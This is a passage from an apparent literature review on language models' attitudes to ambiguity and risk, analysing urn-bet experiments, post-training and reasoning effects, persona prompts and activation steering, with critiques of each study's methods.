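- for a bet on black, 1 / (1 + exp(−α(p − ½)))

The formula's chances of choosing the known urn for red and for black always add up to 1, because a chooser who is pessimistic about red must be optimistic about black. With α = 20 and p = 0.4, for example, they are 88% and 12%. In the experiment by Bini and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the known urn 100% of the time for both colours, which no values of α and p can reproduce. The closest fit is 50% for each colour, which the formula also predicts for a chooser who picks at random. A perfectly consistent preference for known odds could therefore be mistaken for insensitivity to expected utility.

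A model that is indifferent but always breaks ties in favour of the known urn would cause the same problem. Helzner notes that SEU allows any choice among equally good options. The formula, however, requires ties to be split evenly.

Estimating a model's beliefs, to see whether it assigns the unknown urn a low chance of winning, doesn't solve this problem. In Helzner's simulations, choices under uncertainty revealed little about beliefs and utilities separately at realistic sample sizes, because a change in one could largely offset a change in the other. Adding choices with stated odds should have helped to estimate the utilities, since beliefs play no part in those choices, but it reduced the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% when the total number of choices was held constant.

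Detecting ambiguity aversion with this kind of model would require a different way of valuing each bet. Maxmin expected utility, which values a bet by its worst case, is one candidate, but its values have sharp corners where the worst case switches from one probability to another, and Helzner's estimation method needs smooth curves. A theory published in 2005 by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji would be easier to substitute. It values a bet by averaging its expected utility over the possible mixes of balls, with extra weight on the bad mixes if the chooser is ambiguity-averse. Both bets on the unknown urn can then be worth less than the bets on the known one, so always choosing the known urn would no longer look like random choice.

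## Comparisons of base, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained models

Researchers could measure how post-training changes a model's ambiguity attitude by offering it the same urn bets before and after each stage of training. The main studies that compare training stages have instead used gambles with stated odds, so their results concern risk, and only some of those results are relevant to ambiguity.

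### What carries over from stated odds

Findings about consistency under known probabilities apply fairly well to unknown ones. If a model makes inconsistent choices even when every probability is given, it probably has no stable attitude to unknown probabilities either. Findings about general caution may also apply, because a model that training has made cautious about everything may also avoid an urn with unknown contents.

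Changes in a model's risk aversion may not affect its ambiguity aversion at all, because risk aversion gives no reason to prefer either of Ellsberg's urns. In the experiment by Bini and colleagues, the four main models differed widely in their attitudes to risk, but all of them chose the known urn every time. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted a 50–50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, while Claude 3 Opus turned it down in 66% of its replies and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites similar evidence from people, an experiment that tried to reduce their aversion to compound risk, in which the odds are known but come in several stages. The treatment had no effect on their ambiguity aversion.

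Choices between gambles may not predict how a model handles everyday risks. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 recent models and analysed the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to have a meaningful score. Each model chose between gambles and sure payments, filled in a questionnaire about risk-taking, and gave advice on 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The gamble choices did not predict how risky a model's advice was, but the questionnaire scores did. A model that scored one point higher on the questionnaire's seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often.

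Dilemmas like the career change don't state the odds, so they are closer to ambiguity than the gambles are. The option with unknown odds is usually also the one with more to lose, so a model that advises against it may be avoiding the larger loss rather than the ambiguity. But if a model's choices between gambles don't predict its advice on a career change, those choices are weak evidence of how it would bet on an urn with unknown contents.

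### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

In an early experiment, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested how training a model to behave well affects its attitude to risk. They fine-tuned four copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, starting from a version that the company OpenPipe had prepared for further training. One copy learned from examples of harmless answers, one from helpful answers, one from honest answers and one from all three. Each trait had only about 60 question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers held back a quarter of them for testing. In a typical harmlessness example, the assistant refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

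The researchers asked each model whether it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. They also asked each model 100 times how much of $10 it would put into an investment with a 50% chance of doubling and a 50% chance of losing all its value.

| Model | How it described itself | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Mostly risk-loving | $6.98 |
| Harmless | Risk-neutral | $5.00 |
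| Helpful | Almost always risk-neutral | $4.98 |
| Honest | Risk-neutral or risk-averse | Below $4.98 |
| All three | Risk-averse in about 98% of answers | $1.82 |

The first row is less certain than the others because the paper describes the starting model as mostly risk-neutral in its introduction but mostly risk-loving in its results section.

The shift toward caution in the last row is large, but the investment task is a poor measure of risk neutrality. A model that invests x dollars ends up with either 10 + x or 10 − x dollars, which average $10 for any x. A risk-neutral investor is therefore indifferent between all amounts, while a risk-averse one should invest nothing and a risk-loving one everything. The harmless model invested exactly $5 in all 100 replies. It may only have learned to give the middle answer, which would also explain why it described itself as neutral.

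Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of training have a cumulative effect. However, the combined model was also trained on about three times as many examples as the others, so its extra caution could come from the amount of training. A fifth copy trained on 180 examples of harmlessness alone would have helped to separate the two explanations. A copy trained on 180 examples unrelated to ethics would also have helped, since any fine-tuning on such a small set might disturb a model's answers about money.

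The experiment also doesn't test RLHF. The researchers suggest that the reward function used in alignment training may favour safe actions, but they describe fine-tuning on example answers, with no human raters or reward model. The starting model wasn't strictly a base model either, because OpenPipe had already modified it. The result is best understood as evidence that a small amount of training on good behaviour can make a model much more cautious about money, even though most of the examples had nothing to do with money or risk.

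In one follow-up with only partly known odds, the models divided money between an S&P 500 fund and a 10-year Treasury note. They saw past returns and their standard deviations, but no probabilities. With figures from recessions, the starting model put 43% into stocks and the combined model put in 4%. With figures from other periods, they put in 54% and 35%. So the combined model still responded to evidence, and it was more cautious when the evidence was unfavourable. But stocks are both riskier and harder to predict than Treasury notes, so the task can't show which of these the model was avoiding.

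In another follow-up, the models read companies' earnings calls and predicted whether investment would rise (up to +1) or fall (down to −1). The average score fell from 0.124 for the starting model to 0.001 for the combined one, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution. However, "no information is provided" and "no change" both counted as zero, so the combined model may simply have declined to make a prediction more often.

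### Fitting utility functions to choices

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared base models directly with their instruction-tuned versions. They generated thousands of choices with stated odds. In one example, option A pays $100 or $200 with equal chances, and option B pays $120 with a 60% chance and $140 with a 40% chance. They then looked for a utility function that could predict each model's choices.

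The fitting formula gives the chance of choosing a gamble R over a gamble S:

P(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(R) − U(S))))

Here U is a gamble's expected utility, and β measures how strongly the model responds to differences in U, as α does in Helzner's formula. If utility equals the number of dollars, U is 150 for option A and 128 for option B. A model with β = 0.1 then chooses A 90% of the time, and one with β = 0.01 chooses it only 55% of the time. The shape of the utility function was also unknown, so the researchers tried ten families of functions and reported how well the best one predicted choices they had not used for fitting.

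| Model | Type | Choices predicted | Risk-tolerance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 69.6% | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 93.9% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 74.9% | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 82.7% | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 73.7% | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 60.1% | 24.9 |

The last column gives scores on a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which 23 to 28 is average. Both instruction-tuned models scored slightly lower than their base versions, so post-training seems to have made them a little more cautious. The effect on consistency was larger. The share of predictable choices rose by 24 percentage points for Llama and 8 for Qwen.

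A model's choices can be predictable without maximizing expected value. The best-fitting utility function differed between models, and often it was not the steadily flattening curve that implies risk aversion at all stakes. The accuracy figures also need a baseline, because if a base model picks the riskier option 70% of the time regardless of the payoffs, always predicting that option will be right 70% of the time. In one of the two sets of questions, both gambles had the same expected payoff, so a model that maximized expected value would be indifferent between them. If it then answered at random, no utility function could predict its choices.

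According to the paper's abstract, "RLHF-aligned" models fit the utility functions worse than instruction-tuned ones. The label must refer to the mathematics model and the DeepSeek model, since the other four are either base models or instruction-tuned. It is misleading because the paper's appendix describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as trained to align with human preferences, while the DeepSeek model is a smaller model that inherits its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The two models' low scores are therefore not evidence about RLHF.

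The 60.1% figure is doubtful even as a result about reasoning, because the DeepSeek model had little room to reason. Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than a reasoning model normally uses before it answers. Their prompt also pushed the model to reply with a single letter, and they discarded a question if five attempts produced no valid choice.

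The comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions covers only two small models, and the base models may have needed worked examples in the prompt that the others did not. Still, both pairs changed in the same direction. If the result holds more generally, a base model's urn choices will be noisier than those of its instruction-tuned version, and a rise in known-urn choices after training could reflect less noise as well as more ambiguity aversion. For example, a base model that answers at random half the time and otherwise picks the known urn would choose that urn 75% of the time. Training that only removed the randomness would raise this to 100%.

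### Training toward a chosen attitude

Developers can also train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues retrained all six models to choose according to six different utility functions, including risk-averse and risk-seeking ones. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce the target choice, and *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. DPO is related to RLHF but simpler, and it needs no separate reward model.

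After DPO, the models made the target choice in 85% to 98% of new questions, compared with 58% to 97% after supervised fine-tuning. Showing the models up to 40 examples in the prompt instead of retraining them did not work. With four gambles to choose from instead of two, the DPO models still made the target choice 71% to 94% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But on a questionnaire about risk-taking in everyday life, their answers changed mostly for financial risks and much less for risks to health, ethics or social standing.

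The same method of training on preferences produced both cautious and risk-seeking models, so it has no built-in tendency toward caution. If RLHF makes models cautious, the cause must be the raters' preferences. The weak effect outside finance is also a reason to doubt that training on gambles with stated odds would change how a model responds to unknown odds.

A newer method seems to generalize better, at least in some models. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to be averse to risk. Their motive was a proposal that risk-averse AI agents would be safer, because a modest payment could persuade them to cooperate with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. The target utility function was

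u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, rather than its expected value of $50. At high stakes it becomes extremely cautious. One test question offers an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and either option loses $70,000 otherwise. The first option is worth about $14,000 on average and the second about $679,000, but the target answer is the first because a loss is less likely. By design, this training moves a model away from choosing the option with the higher expected value.

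The researchers wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and put it in the prompt of one copy of the model. A second copy answered 960 open-ended prompts about uncertain decisions without seeing the description, and training made its answers more like those the first copy would give. None of the prompts offered two options with numerical probabilities. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on gambles, with supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

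All of the models then answered four kinds of question that differed from the original gambles. The best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, while the Qwen models trained on gambles made it 46% to 57% of the time. For Gemma, training on gambles worked at least as well as character training.

One of the four kinds of question replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely" and "unlikely", so the odds were only partly known. None of the training studies comes closer to testing ambiguity, but the results I've quoted average over all four kinds, and the target answer depends on avoiding losses rather than vague odds.

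The largest Gemma model also overshot its target and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it would still take a good gamble. Such a model may have learned a general habit of caution, which could well extend to urns with unknown contents.

### Has RLHF made newer models more human-like?

Bini and colleagues compared the four best models in their study with four older ones. On the six questions about preferences, the newer models gave the typical human answer about 27 percentage points more often. Larger models gave it about 22 points more often than smaller ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that RLHF partly explains why advanced models answer more like humans, because their training relies on it more and it teaches models to match human preferences.

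This idea can't be tested with their data, because all twelve models had gone through RLHF and the paper records only whether a developer used it, not how much or how well. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus are both listed as trained with a combination of human and AI feedback, yet Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions and Claude 3 Opus to four. Other things also changed between generations. Meta, for example, increased its training text from about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and a model trained on more human text might imitate people better even without feedback from raters.

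The 27-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 52 points. It is based on only six questions, one of which involves unknown odds.

On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, the newer models were instead about 41 points more rational. This is consistent with the RLHF explanation, because raters can check a probability against the right answer, but a choice between two gambles often has no right answer, so they may reward whatever sounds sensible to them. A direct test would be to ask the same six questions of the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta has published.

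*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested more recent models on gambles with stated odds and expected values from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the largest gambles. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral at all stakes. The paper suggests that models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious at higher stakes, or that post-training may teach caution when the consequences are serious. Neither explanation is enough by itself, since the two models that stayed close to neutral also learned from human text and went through post-training.

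### What the explanations predict for urns

These studies point to three ways training could shape a model's ambiguity attitude. The model might imitate human text, learn caution from raters or from examples of a careful assistant, or learn to calculate from training on problems with correct answers. Researchers could use urn bets to distinguish these possibilities.

| Explanation | When aversion appears | Unlikely gains | When the model gives up the known urn |
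|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Already in the base model | Prefers unknown odds | Once its odds fall slightly below one half |
| Learned caution | During post-training | Avoids unknown odds | Only once its odds are much worse |
| Training on correct answers | Fades during post-training | Indifferent at equal average odds | As soon as its odds fall below one half |

Each explanation has some support from studies that used stated odds. Ouyang and colleagues produced a jump in risk aversion, which fits learned caution and shows that caution doesn't require human raters. Dhoot and colleagues found that, in all four of their models, statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than rules for particular situations. So even if no rater saw a bet, training a model to be a careful assistant might also make it careful about unknown odds.

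Fish and colleagues also found that models often treated gambles for $10 or less as mathematics problems and gave the answer with the highest expected value, which is consistent with training on correct answers. Differences between the models became clear only when the researchers raised the prizes to $1,000 or more. A recent model might therefore calculate its answer to a $20 urn bet but behave more cautiously with more at stake. Even a model that calculates could still pick the known urn out of habit, because the urns tie on expected value.

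The explanations are also compatible. A base model might learn mild ambiguity aversion from human text, become more averse when raters reward caution, and become less averse when it trains on mathematics. Comparing only the first and last versions could then show no change, even though two training stages had large, opposite effects.

Olmo 3 would be well suited to testing how ambiguity attitudes change during training, because the Allen Institute for AI has published versions from different training stages. Tak and colleagues included Olmo 3 in their urn experiment but did not compare these stages. A test should measure matching probabilities at each stage, because the share of known-urn choices could stay at 100% while ambiguity aversion grew or shrank.

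## Comparisons with and without step-by-step reasoning

When the odds are stated, language models that reason in writing are much more likely to choose the bet with the higher expected value. Reasoning has much less effect on their choices between urns with known and unknown contents. Almost all the evidence on reasoning comes from bets with stated odds, though Tak and colleagues also offered urn bets to models with thinking mode on and off.

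Researchers have compared reasoning models with conversational ones, switched thinking mode on and off, and asked conversational models to show their steps. Results from one method may not apply to the others, partly because a conversational model may have had little training in using written steps to reach an answer.

### Models trained to reason

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 American participants on three pairs of gambles with stated odds.

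| Option A | Average payoff | Option B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

The researchers also presented each pair as losses, swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. Each model answered every version ten times. In another set of questions, the researchers replaced the probabilities with a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

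They then measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The three frontier reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for all the conversational models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat). The human participants' correlation was only 0.14, but the gambles resemble classic ones that psychologists designed to elicit choices that depart from expected value, so people would probably score higher on more ordinary gambles.

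The conversational models did not closely match people's choices either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with the participants' choices. A model can therefore deviate from maximizing expected value in different ways than people do.

A correlation of 1 sounds like proof of risk neutrality, but three pairs of gambles can't establish that. Suppose a chooser's utility is the amount of money raised to the power ρ, so that ρ = 1 means risk neutrality and lower values mean risk aversion. This chooser takes option A in the first pair if

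0.33 × 100^ρ > 0.34 × 96^ρ

which is true for any ρ above about 0.73. Matching the expected-payoff agent on the second pair requires ρ above 0.63, and on the third pair ρ below 1.24. A chooser with ρ = 0.8 therefore makes the same choices as the agent every time, despite valuing a coin flip for $100 at only $42.

The paper's own estimates show the same problem. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula with four adjustable parameters to each model's choices. For GPT-5.1, they estimated the parameter corresponding to ρ at 0.87, which is outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. The formula predicts GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly, but it does so with very different parameter values too. The result is therefore compatible with the caution that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed about large gambles in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. A model that gave up 8% of expected value to avoid risk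 would value the 80% chance of $5,000 at about $3,680 and still prefer it to $3,500.

### Is mathematical training the cause?

Ge and colleagues compared related open models to find out what separates the two groups. For each model, the table shows the correlation between the choices the fitted formula predicted and the model's actual choices.

| Model | Odds stated | Only past payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
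| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the odds were stated, the mathematics and thinking versions were far more predictable, and their choices correlated strongly with those of the expected-payoff agent. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

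The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 complicate this conclusion. The thinking version already fitted the formula perfectly after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of its post-training. DPO and reinforcement learning then made no systematic difference when the odds were stated. Ge and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the two kinds of model diverge during supervised fine-tuning.

But according to their appendix, the fine-tuning of the 7B instruction-tuned version began from the fine-tuned thinking version, so the instruction-tuned model had already been through the training that seemed to produce such orderly choices. After its own fine-tuning, the fit fell from 1.00 to 0.80. The new training may have overwritten what the model had learned. A simpler explanation is that the model could still do the arithmetic but no longer wrote it out before answering. Models trained for mathematics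 usually also learn to write out their working, so comparing finished models can't separate the effect of mathematical skill from the effect of doing so.

The questions with past payoffs are closer to ambiguity, because the model has to estimate the odds from a limited sample. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the expected-payoff agent on these questions, while the frontier conversational models moved much further from it. Most of the open reasoning models also moved considerably. However, both options came with a record of payoffs, so the models never had to choose between known and unknown odds. The results therefore show that some reasoning models can stay close to the expected-payoff agent when they have data instead of stated probabilities, but they don't show whether these models avoid options that come with neither.

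### Thinking mode in the same model

Qwen3's thinking mode allows a cleaner comparison. Tak and colleagues offered a choice between a guaranteed payment of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. One such choice is between a guaranteed $20 and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. With a prize of $45 instead, the gamble is worth $18.

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched from the certain payment to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became the better bet. Models that answered without thinking often chose the gamble at about the same rate whether it was better or worse than the certain payment. These prompts included no instruction to maximize money, so the thinking models seem to have adopted that goal by default.

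Tak and colleagues also tested whether the models distort probabilities. People tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. A common formula for this turns a stated probability p into a decision weight

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. When α is 0.65 and β is 1, a 10% chance counts as about 18% and a 90% chance as about 79%. Qwen3-4B's weights in thinking mode were close to the stated probabilities.

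In a series of coin flips with gains and losses of $5 to $14, it also showed little sign of giving losses more weight than equal gains. Without step-by-step reasoning, some models were more likely to accept a coin flip when the possible loss was larger. Tak and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a failure to understand the task, since it doesn't match any recognizable attitude to losses.

Finally, the researchers tested four axioms that together imply expected utility.

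- *Completeness* requires a definite comparison between any two options. A model failed if it declined to compare them or changed its answer when their order changed.
- *Transitivity* rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
- *Continuity* implies a single switching point as a gamble's odds improve. One test compared $20 for certain with a gamble on $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points.
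- *Independence* requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options leaves the preference unchanged.

Thinking models complied more often, but the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so those tests mostly measure whether it can follow that instruction. The choices between a gamble and a guaranteed payment are better evidence of how thinking models choose without being told what to maximize.

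The sharp switch in those gambles may also exaggerate the model's certainty, because Tak and colleagues always took the most likely next word. But this rule can't explain why the switch came at the right place, or why non-thinking models' choices barely responded to expected value under the same rule. A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared answers with and without thinking from the same weights in only two small Qwen3 models. For Olmo 3, they had to compare separate thinking and instruction-tuned versions.

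### Asking for steps in the prompt

Simply asking for steps is much less effective. Bini and colleagues gave their twelve older models a four-step procedure for choosing between gambles:

1. List every level of wealth that could result from each option.
2. Calculate the utility of each level, using a function that flattens as wealth rises.
3. Multiply each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

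The prompt also included an instruction for the model to think of itself as a rational investor. The share of rational answers was about 10 percentage points lower with the procedure added than with that instruction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison used only three questions, all with stated odds.

The procedure may have failed because of the answer format. If the researchers kept their usual format, which puts the choice first, the models had to choose before they could calculate anything.

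A model could also follow the steps correctly and still get a "human-like" answer. One of the three questions is the 50–50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, and the study counts accepting it as rational. The procedure doesn't specify the utility function or the starting wealth. With logarithmic utility, a standard choice, someone with wealth W should accept only if

(W + 110)(W − 100) > W²

This is true only when W is more than $1,100. If a model's answer assumed an investor with $1,000, rejecting the bet would therefore be correct.

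Bini and colleagues also gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge gambles and told them to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The researchers blame information overload, but the detailed description of the human answers may instead have made the models more likely to give them. With only three questions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the summary clearly didn't help.

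Ge and colleagues asked models for only the letter of their chosen option, the letter and one sentence of explanation, or the letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most conversational models closer to maximizing expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from it.

Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models respond to a request for mathematics by writing more without reasoning better. The prompt's wording may also matter, because it asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could answer first and then justify its choice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the effect of explaining before choosing.

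These requests affected reasoning models less than conversational models, but more than the paper's abstract implies. Four of the seven reasoning models barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed significantly when asked for a mathematical explanation.

Having too few tokens for reasoning may also explain why Wang and colleagues' distilled reasoning model fitted utility functions poorly, while Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models fitted their formula almost perfectly. Ge and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, about 20 times Wang and colleagues' limit. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had unremarkable results under the short limit and a near-perfect fit under the long one.

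The tests also differed in their models and gambles. Ge and colleagues used the full DeepSeek-R1 and three pairs of gambles with unequal expected values, whereas many of Wang and colleagues' gambles had equal expected values. Rerunning the distilled model on the same questions with a longer limit would show how much of the difference the limit explains.

### Why the urn choices barely change

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B still picks the known urn almost every time. If thinking makes the model calculate, the most likely explanation is that a calculation settles the first kind of choice but not the choice between urns.

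With stated odds, the model multiplies 0.40 by $55, gets $22, and compares it with $20, so the arithmetic favours one option regardless of which the model tended to choose before. In the urn bet, the same arithmetic gives $15 for the known urn, but the prompt doesn't give the number of red balls in the other urn. The model either treats red and black as equally likely and gets a tie, or assigns no probability and has no number to compare with $15. Neither result identifies a better option, but the prompt requires a choice, so the model may still favour the known urn, as most models do without step-by-step reasoning.

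Other results from Tak and colleagues fit this explanation. Thinking also failed to produce sensible choices in two tasks where the prompt didn't supply the formula or market price needed to calculate an answer. When pricing everyday objects such as a mug, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode would sell for about $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 to buy, so a trader could profit by buying from it and selling back. It also required less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B, however, handled delays more sensibly with thinking on or off.

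In a published reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It determined that the answer depended on the interest rate, wrote repeatedly that the question didn't give one, and finally answered "Indifferent", which the urn prompt did not allow as an answer.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested how models choose among three options that each have an expected value of 0.5 points. The options, written in mathematical symbols, were a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. When the models could declare indifference, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in all 200 trials and the conversational model GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to choose, both took the certain gain in every valid trial. In one trace, o3 calculated the three equal values and then wrote, "A natural tie-breaker is to select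 the risk-free option."

GPT-4o also chose the certain gain, so this preference isn't peculiar to reasoning models. But the certain gain was the option labelled first, and GPT-4o may have picked the first of several equal options. The trace makes that explanation less likely for o3. The result shows that a model can calculate perfectly and still have a strong, predictable preference that appears only when the calculation ends in a tie. Someone who saw only the forced choices would conclude that o3 was risk-averse, although it had just rated the same options equally good.

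Payne describes the rule as an aversion to variance. The three options have variances of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, so the rule favors the certain gain. But the two urn bets have the same variance for a single draw, so a model that applied the rule correctly would reach a second tie rather than choose the known urn.

The model must therefore favour the known urn for some other reason. It might mistake uncertainty about the odds for variance in the payoff, as Whelan suspects some people do. If every mix from 0 to 50 red balls is equally likely, the chance of winning has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points for the unknown urn and zero for the known one. The model might also follow a looser rule, such as preferring whichever option is better specified or described as "known". It might recognize Ellsberg's problem and repeat the usual human answer, or it might be genuinely averse to ambiguity.

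Describing the second urn fully could narrow this down. The prompt could say that a computer picks the number of red balls from 0 to 50, with each number equally likely, which would make the chance of winning exactly one half. If a thinking model still chose the simple urn every time, the cause would probably be the extra stage or the spread of possible mixes. The missing information would be the more likely cause if the preference disappeared.

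How models break ties also seems to depend on the scenario. Payne put the same three payoffs into scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises, and asked five models to choose. Whether a scenario described gains or losses affected the reasoning models at least as much as the others. In a border dispute, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 took more risk when facing losses, and turning thinking on reduced the difference only slightly. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time. In one trace it then chose negotiation because that was safe, and in another it chose a military response to deter the opponent.

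This appears to contradict Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models were hardly affected by such wording. But their gambles had unequal expected values, so a model that calculated them had a reason to ignore the wording. Payne's options had equal expected values, so the wording could affect the choice even if the model calculated. Unknown urns are more like Payne's options, and the story may influence a model's choice between them just as much.

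Reading a model's reasoning about the urns could reveal its tie-breaking rule, but the sample traces that Tak and colleagues printed cover money, delays and moral questions, not urns. One of them also gives a reason not to take such traces at face value. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't actually receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then it chose the $30.

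## Experiments with personas, roles and emotions

A sentence or two at the start of a prompt can make a language model much bolder or more cautious when the odds are stated. The evidence on unknown odds comes from only one experiment, in which Tak and colleagues told a model to act sad before asking it to choose between Ellsberg's urns. The model's choices shifted in the opposite direction from those of sad people.

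### Sadness and the unknown urn

A 2016 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and two co-authors found that sadness made people less averse to unknown odds. Tak and colleagues used this result as their benchmark and looked for the same effect in Qwen3-4B. They made the model "sad" in two ways and compared its urn choices with its usual ones.

In one method, the researchers used a persona prompt to tell the model to pretend to be a person feeling sad, with examples of how such a person might talk. They adjusted the strength with words such as "highly".

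The other way was activation steering, which leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's internal state as it writes. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. Tak and colleagues compared these lists for sad and neutral texts and found a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of text. They then pushed the model in that direction at every token it wrote, replacing h with

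h + β × v / ‖v‖

Because v is divided by its length, ‖v‖, β alone sets the size of the push. The researchers applied this push to two layers of Qwen3-4B, with β between 20 and 40.

The persona prompt slightly increased the model's preference for the known urn. Steering reduced this preference, especially for larger prizes, and a larger β reduced it further. Steering also reduced the preference in the thinking version of Olmo 3, but Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic.

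The rise under the persona prompt was small partly because Qwen3-4B already chose the known urn almost every time. Sad people choose the known urn less often, and the model had plenty of room to do the same, but it kept choosing that urn almost every time, however strongly the prompt was worded.

Tak and colleagues consider the steered model more human-like because it moved toward neutrality. But it may also have become more confused, and random choices would look the same as neutrality on their index. In their tests with stated odds, strong steering made Qwen3-4B less responsive to expected value. In a published trace, Qwen3-8B, steered toward fear, loses track of whether it should pick the better or the worse option and writes, "I'm shaking. Wait, no, I'm not." Confusion alone doesn't obviously explain why the effect was larger for bigger prizes, so their interpretation may still be right.

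A simple check would be to make the unknown urn clearly worse, for instance by stating that at most 15 of its 50 balls are red. A model that had only lost its ambiguity aversion would still choose the known urn, but a confused model often wouldn't. Steering with a random vector of the same length would also help separate the effect of sadness from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

Tak and colleagues suggest that a prompted model reasons about how an emotion *should* affect a choice, much as a person might when asked to predict a stranger's behaviour. This could explain why the persona prompt shifted the model's choices in the wrong direction. Most people would probably guess that a sad person is pessimistic and plays safe, but sadness was found to reduce ambiguity aversion, so a model that relies on common beliefs about sadness would get the effect wrong. The published traces don't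 include urn choices, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Fear and anger when the odds are stated

Common beliefs about how emotions affect risk-taking are more accurate for fear and anger. In studies with stated odds, fear tends to make people more cautious and anger tends to make them take more risks. Persona prompts shifted Qwen3-4B in the same directions. When Tak and colleagues told it to act afraid, it almost never chose a gamble over a guaranteed payment, even if the prompt asked for only mild fear. When they told it to act angry, it often gambled even though the guaranteed payment was worth more.

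The researchers describe the effect of the fear prompt as extreme, but these gambles can't establish that. Even the best of them paid only 15% more on average than the guaranteed payment, so a moderately cautious chooser would refuse them all. If utility is the amount of money raised to the power ρ, this includes any chooser with ρ below about 0.7. A chooser with ρ = 0.7 values a coin flip for $100 at about $37, which is cautious but not extreme.

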